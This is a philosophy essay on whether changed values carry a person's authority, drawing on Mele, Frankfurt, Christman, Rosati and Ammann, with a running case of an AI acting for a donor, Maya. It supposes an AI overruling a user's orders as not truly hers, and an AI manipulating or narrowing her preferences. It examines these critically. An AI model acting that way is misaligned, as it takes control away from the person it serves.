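The hardest case for the view is someone who sincerely endorses values that somebody else put in her head. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Beth is a philosopher whose dean wishes she were as productive as her colleague Ann. The dean has brainwashers secretly instill Ann's values in Beth. Beth then reflects on her priorities, finds that they fully support a life devoted to philosophical work, and embraces that life wholeheartedly.

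Suppose Beth asks the dean to cancel her leave and double her workload. She stands behind the request, so if her current commitments decide the matter, it seems the dean should grant it. Most people would object, especially since the dean paid for this result. Beth's approval of the change can't answer the objection, because it comes from the values the brainwashers gave her.

A defender can accept the result, as Cyr (2018) does for free will in *Carving a Life from Legacy*. Cyr supports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's view that people act freely if they are moved by the desires they want to be moved by, wherever those desires came from. If people could act freely only if they had earlier controlled what they are like, they would have had to exercise that control freely too. That would require still earlier control, and so on back to before they were born. So if anyone is ever free, people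 must be able to act freely from characters they didn't make. Cyr concludes that manipulated people can do so too, even in a version of the story in which Beth used to be exceptionally sweet and kills a neighbor after psychologists implant a cruel man's values in her. He adds that freedom comes in degrees and that Beth has less of it than an ordinary adult.

Talbert (2009) argues in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that values that guide someone's decisions in the normal way are necessarily her own. Beth has reasons for what she does, unlike a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but no interest in hearing anything. He distinguishes her from the brainwashed soldiers in *The Manchurian Candidate*, whose captors bypass their values entirely. If Beth deliberately injures Ann to get ahead, Ann can reasonably blame her and needn't react as if a wild animal had mauled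 her. Talbert also finds it implausible that Beth could live by these values for ten years without ever deserving praise or blame.

These arguments are about freedom and blame, so using them to defend Beth's authority requires a further, shakier inference. Ann can hold Beth responsible for an injury even if the dean has no right to rely on Beth's request. A travel agent who knows nothing about the brainwashing should cancel Beth's holiday when she asks, but it doesn't follow that the dean may treat her new enthusiasm as permission to double her workload.

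The defender's other reply adds the condition that current values count only if the person is answerable for them. Westlund, in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, explains owning a motive in roughly these terms. She finds talk of ownership useful because it suggests that people are answerable for the motives they act on, and she has never been much tempted by the idea that people govern themselves only when a "true" self is in charge.

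Whether this condition excludes Beth's new values depends on what the brainwashers left intact. Franklin-Hall discusses a woman who loses all memory of her life before an accident but is otherwise unimpaired. She isn't responsible for the change in her values, but she can examine the reasons behind her former ones, particularly if someone tells her what they were, and she is answerable for the values she adopts from then on. If Beth can likewise examine the reasons behind the values of her old, less driven life, her new values seem to meet the condition. They fail it if the procedure destroyed her ability to appreciate what she used to care about, which for Franklin-Hall includes appreciating it emotionally as well as understanding it. Mele makes the case harder by supposing that Beth cannot get rid of her new values. She might then defend them very well and still be unable to abandon them,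 whatever anyone said in reply.

The chapter *Answerability* argues against Westlund that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, which also depends on a person's external circumstances. Anyone who agrees has to look beyond what Beth now stands behind, perhaps to how she came to do so. Maya's case is easier for both replies because the AI gave her an argument that she could examine, repeat to a friend and reject.

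### The cost of discounting current commitments

To set aside an order because the value behind it isn't really Maya's, the AI would need a way to tell which values are hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* distinguishes influences that make "a mockery of our authority" over our own actions from those that are an ordinary part of deciding for ourselves. Philosophers agree about extreme cases such as brainwashing, but the general distinction is described there as extremely elusive. An AI that had to draw it would be using its own contested theory to decide which of Maya's orders counted, even if letting it do so seems safer.

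An AI could use such a theory against almost any order. Maya's concern for distant children came from an argument with an AI, and her love of pianos may have come from a teacher she had when she was six. The AI could discount either the nets or the pianos, depending on which it preferred. If Maya protested, it could attribute the protest to the same bad influence. By the same reasoning, Bob's doctor could operate on him after deciding that his refusal came from a frightening television drama.

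*Answerability* describes a similar problem, the "agency dilemma". Harsh circumstances seem to undermine people's autonomy, but calling people nonautonomous for that reason seems to erase their agency and disrespect what they value. If talking with an AI were enough to discredit a value, someone who talked with one every day might soon have few values left that the AI had to respect.

Mistakes are also easier to correct if the AI obeys. If it follows an order that Maya gave because of a bad argument, she can change her mind and redirect the next payment. If it wrongly overrules her, she can't fix this with another order, because it may overrule that one too. This argument is weaker when she wants to give away the whole endowment at once. The AI can then give her the best argument for pianos and ask her to confirm the order the next day, but the decision is still hers.

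If the AI pressed Maya too hard, a defender of current commitments can say that it was wrong to do so but must still obey the resulting order, even if that is the order it argued for.

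## The objection that revised values can be alien to the person

Suppose the AI follows Maya's order, and a month later the charity reports that its staff have hung two thousand nets in two districts. Maya checks the figures, finds no errors, and goes back to a letter from a piano teacher, which she reads twice. She still thinks the argument about distance was sound and hasn't withdrawn the order, but nothing about the nets moves her.

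Philosophers speak of alienation when something is supposed to be a person's good or value but fails to engage that person. Someone who trusts informed reflection may say that Maya would care about the nets if she were better informed, but the actual Maya doesn't care about them. Someone who goes by current commitments has to decide whether Maya has a commitment, since she means the order but feels nothing for its purpose.

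### Railton's constraint

Peter Railton, who also invented Lonnie-Plus, gave the best-known statement of the objection. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he wrote that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must have some connection with what that person would find at least a little attractive. He thought that denying this meant accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The constraint covers only intrinsic goods, so a filling can still be good for someone who hates going to the dentist.

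Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* gives the example of Ann, who finds her job tedious and meaningless. Her family manipulates her, and her religion only shames her. A theory on which her job, family and religion were still intrinsically good for her would seem to leave out her own perspective.

Railton qualifies this, however, by saying that the person must find the thing attractive "at least if he were rational and aware". A man who has heard only military marches may have no interest in string quartets, but they can still be good for him if he would like them once he had heard some. Railton needs the qualification because he himself appeals to a fully informed adviser.

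Philosophers also disagree about what kind of engagement the constraint requires. On a version that Fanciullo takes from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, something is good for a person only if she has the right sort of valuing attitude toward it. Fanciullo thinks this asks too much. Infants and cats can't value anything in this sense, but health is surely good for them. He also imagines someone who spends a lifetime enjoying food, dancing and books without ever valuing enjoyment. Her life still seems clearly better for her than one spent staring at a wall. He proposes that the constraint should require only that a person have some positive feeling in connection with the thing.

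Maya's reaction to the report might satisfy Dorsey's version and fail Fanciullo's, since she judges the nets worth buying but feels nothing. The reverse could also have happened if she had rejected the argument about distance but been unable to forget a child in one of the charity's photographs. She would then have been engaged in Fanciullo's sense, although her values wouldn't have changed.

All of this concerns what is good for Maya, but she isn't buying the nets for her own good. Many people give to charity from a sense of duty, without any warmth, and that is no reason for a bank to question their donations. So Maya's coldness isn't enough reason to cancel her order. It matters because it raises doubt about whether the value behind the order is hers, and that doubt is greater when the only person who cares about the value is hypothetical.

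### Rosati's second condition

Connie Rosati argued in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) that Railton's kind of qualification isn't enough. She had criticized full-information accounts like his in a paper a year earlier. One of her arguments there, Norlin (1995) explains in a review, was that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. An imaginary adviser's enthusiasm doesn't obviously provide that connection. If Maya is indifferent to what she would want after learning every fact, then telling her that she would want nets gives her nothing to care about.

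Her 1996 proposal has two parts, which Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, sets out in detail. Applied to Maya, they are roughly these:

1. Under ideal conditions for judging her own good, Maya would want her actual self to choose the nets. She has to judge this as someone about to step into her actual self's position.
2. Under ordinary conditions, when she is awake, sober and not depressed or overcome by emotion, the actual Maya cares what she would want under those ideal conditions.

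The second part prevents a theorist from choosing the ideal conditions without regard to the person. It doesn't require Maya to feel any attraction to nets. A week before the conversation, she may have had no interest in malaria but, if asked, might well have said that she cared what she would think after hearing the best arguments.

Hawkins rejects the proposal because people disagree about which conditions to trust. One person trusts what she concludes after prayer, while another trusts what she concludes after a week with a spreadsheet. Some conditions may reliably reveal a person's good, but not everyone necessarily cares about those conditions, and people who care about different ones have no link to their good.

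That objection seems right against a theory of well-being, but it is much weaker against a claim about authority, because a person's commitments can have authority even when they are mistaken. Suppose Maya trusts the conclusions she reaches by talking things over with her sister. Her sister may know little about malaria, and there may be better ways to find out what is good for Maya. An AI acting for Maya still has a reason to let them talk before it sends a large sum, because she accepts this kind of reflection as her own.

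### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith pushes the worry about ideal selves further. He thinks a being with full information would be nothing like a well-read human, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, called galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe his ideal world, where light bounces in complicated patterns among tiny machines that are computing something Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe suggests it resembles happiness, and also compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him this would be a terrible mistake.

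Carlsmith stipulates that Joe would come to agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same enhancement. This doesn't help Joe decide, because he would agree with all sorts of things if his brain were rewired thoroughly enough, and he has no independent way to tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone wrong. Asking whether galaxy Joe is still the same person doesn't help much either, because even if he is, Joe would still have no idea why anyone would want the light.

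Rosati's second condition is a useful way to state the difficulty. Joe may care about what he would want with full information while he pictures a calmer, better-read version of himself, then stop caring once he sees what full information involves.

Maya's situation is less strange than Joe's. She knows what a sick child is and what a mosquito net does, and she can explain why a person might spend money on nets. If the nets are alien to her, it is because she can't bring herself to care about them, whereas Joe can't understand what he is supposed to care about. An AI could help Maya by giving her time or taking her to see the nets in use, but it would have to enhance Joe before he could see the appeal of the light.

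### When the new value engages her

So far, Joe has only met galaxy Joe. Suppose he goes through with the enhancement and comes to adore the light patterns. Or, less drastically, suppose that by spring Maya reads the charity's reports as eagerly as she used to read letters from piano teachers. Has adopting the new value ended the alienation, or has it only replaced the person who would have objected?

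Hawkins's account supports the view that the revision has cured the alienation. She applies the constraint only to goods that a person has now. Her example is Samia, a newspaper writer who gets no pleasure from writing, feels drained by it, and sees no value in it beyond the pay. It is very hard to believe that writing is intrinsically good for Samia now. But if she came to love it next year, her present indifference would be no reason to deny that it was good for her then.

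Hawkins requires that Samia either respond positively to a good when she is aware of it or have a continuing engagement with it. Hawkins adds the second option because nobody responds warmly to a friend or a job at every moment. She doesn't say how often the responses must come, only that requiring constant ones would be too demanding and that a single one isn't enough. Maya's failure to respond to one report is therefore weak evidence about her, though a year of such failures would be much stronger evidence.

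Hawkins presents engagement as a necessary condition, but it would be a poor sufficient one. Beth, the brainwashed philosopher, is thoroughly engaged by her work. Carlsmith describes machines so blissful that their users come to regard time in them as the highest good. Someone who cares about things other than pleasure might wonder whether the machines show their users something she has missed or simply addict them. She can't tell from the users' enthusiasm, because they would be enthusiastic either way.

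### What the earlier self could not have recognized

Someone could use a case by the philosopher Richard Arneson to argue that revised values can remain alien to a person even after the person adopts them. Arneson imagines being married to Sam, attached to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these desires at no cost and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Suppose he would be more satisfied over his lifetime if he took it.

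Most people would refuse the pill, and it would be odd to tell them they were overlooking how pleased they would be afterward. A man who neglects his teeth ignores the interests of his older self, who will exist whatever he does and will mind the pain. But nobody will ever have the desires for sermons and television unless Arneson takes the pill, so refusing it leaves no such desires frustrated. The satisfaction it would bring has nothing to do with Sam or anything else he loves now, so it is alien to him now, however complete it would be.

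This objection is a good reason for Arneson not to take the pill and for nobody to give it to him secretly. It is a weaker reason to ignore what he wants once he has taken it. Suppose he swallowed it by accident last year and now asks for a television. His former self would have been appalled, but that shouldn't determine what he can watch for the next thirty years. Giving an earlier self a permanent veto would also abandon the Revision Model's ordinary rule that later conclusions replace earlier ones. Arneson's case is awkward for that model, though, because the pill didn't give him a reason to change his mind.

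So the earlier self's failure to recognize a value counts for more before the change than after it. An AI considering whether to argue Maya out of her love of pianos can't justify this to her by saying it expects her to approve afterward, because at that point only the Maya who loves pianos exists. Once the argument has changed her mind, the AI is dealing with someone who cares about something else and may have good reasons to.

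Rosati's second condition suggests a milder way to consult the earlier self. The AI can ask whether last week's Maya cared what she would conclude after an honest argument, rather than whether she would have recognized the nets as worth her life's work. If she did care, her later conclusion came from a kind of reflection she already trusted. Arneson, by contrast, does not care what he would want after taking a pill.

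### Steps she could follow

On a third position, the cure depends on the steps between the old value and the new one. If each step made sense to the person when she took it, her new value is connected to her old one, even if she couldn't have predicted the new one. Maya took only a few steps from her conflicting beliefs to the nets, and she could follow each of them. Arneson's pill involves no steps, which may be why it seems much worse.

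However, small steps can add up to galaxy Joe. Suppose Joe enhances himself a little each year. Every January he understands why next January's Joe will care about something slightly different, and he agrees to go on. After a million years he loves the light patterns and couldn't explain them to the Joe who liked puppies. Dialects along a coast can work the same way. People in each village understand their neighbors, but people at opposite ends of the coast can't hold a conversation.

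One response is to require that a person be able to explain her revised values to her earlier self. Yudkowsky's rule that a friend must readily agree is similar. The requirement seems sensible as a limit on what an AI may do in someone's name before she has changed, but it is too strict for people who have already changed. Few adults could explain to their six-year-old selves why they care about their marriages, and this doesn't seem to alienate them from their marriages.

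A better requirement for an actual revision is that the person can retrace the steps herself. Maya can say what she used to believe, what the AI pointed out, and why she gave up one belief and not another. Franklin-Hall's example of Don shows how little this can require. Don is a contented husband who can still see what appealed to him about being a bachelor, but he doesn't need an argument that would have persuaded his younger self.

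Retracing also has a limit, because an argument can be easy to follow and still be bad. A patient, clever speaker could lead someone through fifty reasonable-looking steps to a conclusion she would have rejected after a different fifty. If she can recite the steps, she understands how she reached the conclusion, but she might not have reached it with a different speaker.

### Bare persons

There is also a way never to suffer from alienation, which is to hold on to nothing. In 1982 the political philosopher John Rawls described people like this while criticizing a form of utilitarianism that ranks everyone's overall situation on a single scale. The scale can be written as

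w = u(x, y)

where x lists a person's circumstances, such as her property and her rights, and y lists features of the person herself, including her abilities and her final ends. The result, w, is her overall well-being. Everyone in this society accepts the same function u, and they all try to raise their own w, by changing y as well as x if they can.

Suppose Maya scores 7 with her love of pianos and would score 8 with a passion for nets instead. Then, even while she loves pianos, she would prefer to be the person with the passion for nets. Her love of pianos is only an entry in y, and she should replace it if she gets the chance, just as she would move to a better apartment. Rawls called such people "bare persons". They are ready to abandon any loyalty for a life with greater overall satisfaction, and he thought their lives no longer express a character or a devotion to anything in particular.

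A bare person would take Arneson's pill without hesitation. An AI could also serve her very easily, because it could change her values to whatever was easiest to satisfy and she would be grateful for the change. This is a reason to doubt any account on which only a person's later engagement with a value matters.

A person can change her values after an argument without being a bare person. Maya gave up her devotion to pianos because she came to think that something was wrong with it. If the AI had instead offered her greater satisfaction from collecting stamps, she would have had no reason to accept, and she might have been insulted. A person who is open to argument gives up an attachment when she sees a reason that bears on it, whereas a bare person would give it up simply for greater total satisfaction.

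Someone who dropped every attachment whenever she couldn't answer an argument against it would have almost as few attachments as the people Rawls described, and her values would depend on whoever argued best. A person can be open to argument and still say that she can't answer an objection yet and is keeping an attachment, such as the one to her pianos, for now. An AI that knows many more arguments than she does should expect to hear this quite often, and should not treat it as a failure of reason.

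### Conversions and moral learning

People are often glad of changes they would once have dreaded. Hawkins considers Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasure comes from the devil. Hawkins assumes, only for the example, that pleasure is what makes a life good. On that assumption, Maud would do best to change her religious outlook. But she doesn't want to, and a full description of the pleasures that await her wouldn't change that.

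Hawkins's other example is Martha, an artist with recurring depression. A medication would end the depression and let her have healthy relationships and succeed at other things, but it would also slightly alter her personality and make her art much worse. Even between her depressions, Martha may be unable to identify with the woman she would become. Hawkins argues that the medicated life could still be the best one for her, because we can't always care in advance about what will be good for us.

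If a value remained permanently alien to a person because her earlier self didn't recognize it, then Maud would be estranged from her own pleasures for the rest of her life, even if she was happy with the change. That is hard to believe of someone who plainly enjoys them. But her gladness doesn't prove much either, because a cheerful woman who became as ascetic as Maud used to be could be just as glad to have escaped from pleasure. Each woman would approve of her change by the standards it gave her. Observers who like pleasure will call Maud's change a success and the other woman's a tragedy, but they are judging by their own values.

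Revised values can carry a person's authority even if their former self would have rejected them. Suppose a man cuts his daughter out of his will because she married someone of another religion. Over the next ten years he comes to know his son-in-law, grows ashamed and tells his lawyer to restore her share. The lawyer should do it, even though the man would have been furious at the change when he signed the first will. If another father disinherits his daughter after a sincere conversion to a stricter faith, his lawyer may argue with him and ask who has influenced him, but his former self's disapproval is not enough to stop the new will.

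The father may also have felt little when he first changed his mind. People often reach a moral conclusion before they feel anything about it. Someone who has just given up meat on principle may crave bacon for months, but the principle is already hers. Maya's blank look at the charity's report could be the same kind of delay. The AI should keep buying nets and, if her indifference lasts, ask her whether she still wants it to.

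The AI should be more careful about trying to overcome her indifference. If it sends her a photograph of a different child every morning until she begins to care, her caring is weaker evidence that the value has become her own, because the AI produced that evidence as well as the argument.

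## The view that it depends on how the change came about

In Alfred Mele's story about the dean, the philosophers Ann and Beth end up with the same values. Ann developed hers through the ordinary course of her life, while brainwashers implanted Beth's. If Beth's zeal for overwork has less authority than Ann's, the reason must be how she acquired it. By the same reasoning, Maya's order for nets has authority if the right sort of process changed her mind. Her present conviction isn't enough, and it doesn't matter what she would think after reading everything about malaria.

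### Why endorsement may not be enough

Harry Frankfurt, whose view of free action Cyr defends, denied that the past matters in this way. He thought it matters instead whether a person wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that such a man can call what moves him "a force other than his own". Frankfurt later added that a person must be wholeheartedly behind the desire, and that it must fit in with the rest of her psychology. When a person meets these conditions, he wrote about moral responsibility, "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*).

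Maya meets Frankfurt's conditions. She wants her concern for distant children to determine what she does, and she has no reservations about it. But she would also meet them if the AI had hypnotized her into both the concern and her approval of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the general difficulty. Manipulation can taint a person's judgments about her desires as easily as the desires themselves. If her approval of a desire needs checking, then so does her approval of that approval, and the checking never ends. One way to end this regress is to look at where the approval came from.

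Some philosophers instead look for a difference between Ann and Beth as they are now. David Shoemaker suggests that victims of mind control can't reflect critically on their implanted values or alter them. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, replies that a brainwasher doesn't need to destroy anyone's capacity for reflection. He can make the new values so central that his victim judges the rest of her life by them and seldom thinks to judge the values themselves. Weimer points out that this happens in Mele's story.

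These arguments are about autonomy, meaning whether a person governs her life by values that are her own. They bear on authority because it seems wrong to treat the dean's wishes as Beth's. But hardly anyone could show that everything she cares about has a faultless origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have and which protects them from paternalism, from an ideal of autonomy that perhaps nobody reaches. An AI deciding whether to obey Maya's order should look for the basic kind, so it should not use a test that most adults would fail.

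### Endorsement without interference

Gerald Dworkin kept Frankfurt's idea and put a condition on it. On his formula, which Vice (1999) examines in *Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous if

- she identifies with her desires, goals and values, which he calls authenticity, and
- nothing has influenced this identification so as to make it "in some way alien to the individual", which he calls procedural independence.

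Dworkin knew that the word "alien" doesn't settle which influences count. In the epilogue to *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he says that perhaps the most crucial task is to understand which influences interfere with the rationality of a person's reflection. He contrasts hypnotic suggestion and deception with true information and rational inquiry. When a person has been hypnotized or deceived, we think of someone else as responsible for her reasoning and conclusions.

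Maya seems to pass this test, because the AI told her nothing false and didn't hypnotize her. But it did heavily guide her reasoning. It chose which three of her many beliefs to compare, and it may have mentioned only one way to resolve the conflict between them. Teachers often do the same, and their students' conclusions are still their own. Her case would be clearer if she had looked for another resolution before accepting the AI's.

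Dworkin later weakened his formula. He came to think that brainwashing is objectionable because it damages a person's ability to accept or reject her desires, so he defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on them critically and to accept or change them. Vice objects that a capacity gives a person no control over her life if she never gets to use it. Her example is Isabel Archer, the heroine of Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, who has many mental resources but still can't direct her own life.

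That seems right about a good life, but the weaker formula has some merit as an account of authority. Banks carry out customers' instructions even when the customers could have thought harder about them. If Maya was fully able to question the argument but didn't bother to, she still made a decision, though perhaps a bad one.

### Finding out where a value came from

John Christman's original test, from 1991, is about whether the person went along with the change. As Mele (1993) reports in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

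1. she didn't resist its development while attending to how it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Maya watched her view change and didn't resist, so she passes Christman's test unless she was too exhausted to reflect. But suppose the AI had drafted twelve arguments, predicted her reaction to each, and used the one most likely to persuade her. Maya saw only the argument and not how it was chosen, so the test would also consider whether she would have resisted if she had known. Some people would be furious, and others wouldn't mind because fundraisers do the same.

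Resistance at the time can also be misleading. A man may fight his growing affection for his stepson for a year and then be very glad that he failed. A test of what he thinks of the value now suits his case better. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, holds that a person isn't autonomous with respect to a trait if she would feel deeply alienated from it on reflecting about how it arose. Such alienation is stronger than mild regret. She would find the trait constricting, like an outside force, and would want to reject it and resist its effects. Christman also requires that she be able to change whatever alienates her this way.

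He describes a woman who is devoted to a revolution only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, though she has suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. Her opinion of the kidnapping itself doesn't settle the matter, because people can think their parents were too strict and still accept the characters they ended up with.

An AI could run this test on Maya fairly directly by showing her which arguments it considered, why it chose the one about distance, and what it left out. If she is annoyed with the AI but still wants the nets, she passes. If she now feels that the opinion was never hers, she will presumably cancel the order herself, so the AI won't need a theory of autonomy to decide what to do.

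However, running the test can do some damage. Christman imagines a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on the value of her relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided she is more committed than ever. Questioning one's commitments can weaken them in a similar way. If the AI makes Maya examine the origins of her concern for distant children but never those of her love of pianos, it gives her love of pianos an unfair advantage.

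Beth is a harder case for the later test. Weimer doubts that it can distinguish her from Ann, because a person's present psychology determines how she would respond to the story of her past. Beth might learn that she was brainwashed and feel only gratitude. Christman does exclude reflection under distorting factors that guarantee a particular result, such as intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, or an education that leaves little room for questions. Beth's implanted values may guarantee that she will approve of them, but Ann's values may equally guarantee Ann's approval. To exclude only Beth's reflection, Christman would have to go back to how she acquired her values.

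### Values a person is stuck with

Mele goes back to exactly that. He holds that a person doesn't autonomously possess a value if it is "compelled", in a technical sense. Weimer sets out his sufficient condition for this, which comes to four requirements:

- She acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values.
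- As a result of the bypassing, she is practically unable to shed it. She can't bring about the conditions that would let her give it up, and they aren't going to come about on their own.
- She didn't arrange or perform the bypassing herself.
- Neither now nor earlier has she had other values that would support her identifying with it. Values that she can't shed and that someone implanted without her asking don't count.

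Martin Luther reportedly said he could do no other than stand by his protest, but if he reached his convictions by his own thinking, they weren't compelled. An antidepressant may lead a patient to care about her friends again. The drug bypasses her reasoning, but she chose to take it. Beth, in Mele's example, by contrast, didn't ask for her new values and can't get rid of them. She was already a philosopher, so her old values arguably gave the new ones some support, but Mele plainly intends her as a case of someone whose new values aren't her own.

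Maya's concern for distant children isn't compelled. The argument persuaded her through her own judgment, she could go back to pianos tomorrow, and she had believed long before that evening that a nearby child mattered more than a piano.

Mele's condition for compulsion requires both bypassing and being stuck with the resulting value, so it doesn't cover some unpleasant methods. Suppose the AI had hidden pictures of mosquito nets in the corner of every invoice for a year, until Maya felt vaguely warm toward nets. She could shake off the feeling if she tried, so it isn't compelled. Weimer notes that Mele offers compulsion as only one way a value can fail to be autonomous, so Mele could still object to the pictures for another reason.

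A good history isn't always enough to make a desire autonomous. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who freely decides, after careful reflection, to addict herself to heroin to study the experience. Later she realizes that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges that she should rid herself of the desire, but she can't. Mele therefore proposes that a person doesn't keep a desire autonomously if she rationally judges that it would be best to shed it but is unable to.

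Weimer thinks this still isn't enough. He imagines another addict, whose exceptional willpower would let her quit if she decided to, but who thinks so constantly about her next dose that she never considers quitting. She also needs to be disposed and able to recognize when new evidence gives her reason to reconsider, and to do so rationally.

For Maya, this means the months after the conversation matter as well as the evening it took place. Suppose bad news about the charity keeps arriving, and each time the AI has a soothing explanation ready before she has finished reading. Even if her original change of mind was faultless, she would be losing control of the value, because nothing could now prompt her to reconsider it.

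Mele argues in his recent work that a bad history can keep an agent from being morally responsible, but he does not require a good one. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and a robust ability to shed them. He thinks that if such a being is possible, she could be responsible for the first thing she does, even though she has no past.

Mele's current condition is correspondingly narrow. Roughly, it excuses someone when recent manipulation, without her consent, suddenly and radically transformed a system of values that she was responsible for having. The old system must have kept her from wanting to do the act, and the new one must leave her either unable to do otherwise or able to do so only because of implanted values. Maya's case falls far short of this, because her love of pianos never stopped her from wanting to buy a net. Applied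 to authority, Mele's approach would have an AI obey a person unless it had evidence that her values had a bad history, so she would not lose authority merely because she couldn't remember why she likes pianos.

### Steering and stopping

Ammann's 2023 account of legitimate value change focuses on who directs the change while it is happening. She compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but has an inkling that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts until he appreciates jazz as deeply as a friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and makes its members love it through coercive persuasion and psychoactive substances. Both end up with the same taste, which is not objectionable in itself.

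Ammann concludes that the difference lies in the process. She thinks it is unclear how anyone could judge the change by its result, because the change also alters the standards for judging it. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes procedural properties of institutions. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann (2023) argues that a change is illegitimate when a person lacks the ability to determine the process herself and correct its course, or is significantly impeded in doing so. Daniel could have slowed down, stopped or tried opera instead. The cult exploited Elsa's psychological make-up, so even if she freely chose to attend the first meeting, she had little control over what followed.

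In an intermediate case, a recommendation system shows Finley one jazz video after another, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had no prior inkling of an interest in jazz, and the company's economic interests shaped what the system recommended. Ammann finds the change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. She presents self-determination as a starting point for an account of legitimacy, not a complete one.

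Maya looks closer to Daniel. She was already discussing what else the money could do, which suggests an inkling, and she could have changed the subject. If the AI had brought up malaria every evening for a month while she was trying to choose pianos, she would look more like Finley. Ammann's criterion also covers changes that involve no argument. An assistant that has to guess what its user wants can score better if her wants become simpler, so it might narrow her tastes, without any ill will and perhaps without her ever noticing, until she always asks for a burger and fries.

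A commenter on Ammann's post proposes a different standard: evaluate an AI's actions by the values the person would have had without the AI. This would protect people from an assistant that teaches them to want only burgers. But without the AI, Maya would probably still be buying pianos, so the AI would have to judge the nets by the values she would have had if she had never heard the argument. The commenter admits that the standard might prevent beneficial changes too.

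Ammann would consider that a serious drawback, because she thinks preventing a legitimate change can also wrong someone. A society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them would violate their freedom, even if it never implanted any values in them. She adds that people who want to be able to develop their own values should want the same for everyone else, and that humanity has often been wrong about morality, so people need room to change their minds.

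Even an AI that forbids nothing could make it harder for people to change their values. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, which begins when people replace a rich value with an explicit measure. Once a school records grade averages, students and teachers attend to what the grades capture and tend to overlook curiosity and wisdom. This narrower attention also makes them less likely to notice what the measure leaves out. Suppose Maya's AI rates every proposal by pianos delivered per dollar. Without ever trying to change her mind, it would filter out most of what might have led her to change it. An AI that ignored her order for nets because of her record with pianos would also hinder her, but more directly.

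### Changes that fail the test and still seem fine

Someone might approve of a change, both beforehand and after ideal reflection, even though she couldn't have stopped it halfway. One of Ammann's readers compares this to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping is dangerous. A man with a drinking problem might want to enter a clinic that won't let him leave for thirty days because he expects to want to leave on the third day. He can't correct course once he is inside, but he surely hasn't suffered what Elsa suffered.

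Ammann sees the appeal of this argument. But she isn't sure there is a single idealized self to consult, and she asks how to apply it in practice when she doesn't know what such a self would accept. She therefore keeps her criterion and admits that it will sometimes exclude good changes. For example, if a button would magically make everyone peaceful, her criterion would forbid pressing it unless people could back out.

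The clinic is an easier case than the button because the man chose it. His choice covers the days when he can't leave, much as Mele's condition makes an exception for bypassing that a person arranges herself. Ammann's caution seems right as a rule about what an AI may do to people, because an AI allowed to skip their consent whenever it predicted their approval would often do so.

This view would be less convincing as a rule about whose instructions count after the change. Suppose Elsa left a cult five years ago, knows exactly what it did to her, and still has the love of jazz it gave her. If she asks an assistant to book a jazz concert, it should do so. The cult wronged her in giving her that taste, but ignoring her taste now would only be another way of pushing her around. If she were still in the cult and asked the assistant to send it her savings, her request would be far more suspect,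 because the cult would still be shaping her values.

### Whether a sound argument can violate autonomy

Maya was only given an argument, so these concerns may seem not to apply to her. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering someone reasons to change her mind on a moral matter as an essential way of recognizing her rational agency. An AI that never argued with Maya might be treating her as unable to handle an argument.

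Tsai nevertheless argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that offering reasons can be paternalistic. This happens when the persuader acts out of distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intervenes in matters that are that person's own to decide. Suppose Maya has said that she has considered other causes and is happy with hers, and the AI adds to every piano invoice a paragraph about how many children the money could have saved. Although every paragraph is true, she could reasonably conclude that the AI doesn't trust her to run her own foundation.

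*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts that giving reasons can be objectionable in this way, but disagrees with Tsai about why. It reads Tsai as saying that the persuasion is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, and argues instead that it is wrong because it goes against her will. If so, it matters a great deal whether Maya wanted the conversation. She did on the evening when she changed her mind, but she doesn't want the paragraphs on the invoices. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge or understanding. An AI might do this by giving Maya a finished argument when she had only just begun to think about her priorities.

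These are complaints about how the AI behaved, and they don't obviously cancel the order. Someone who quits smoking after his brother lectures him too often has still decided to quit, even if he is cross with his brother.

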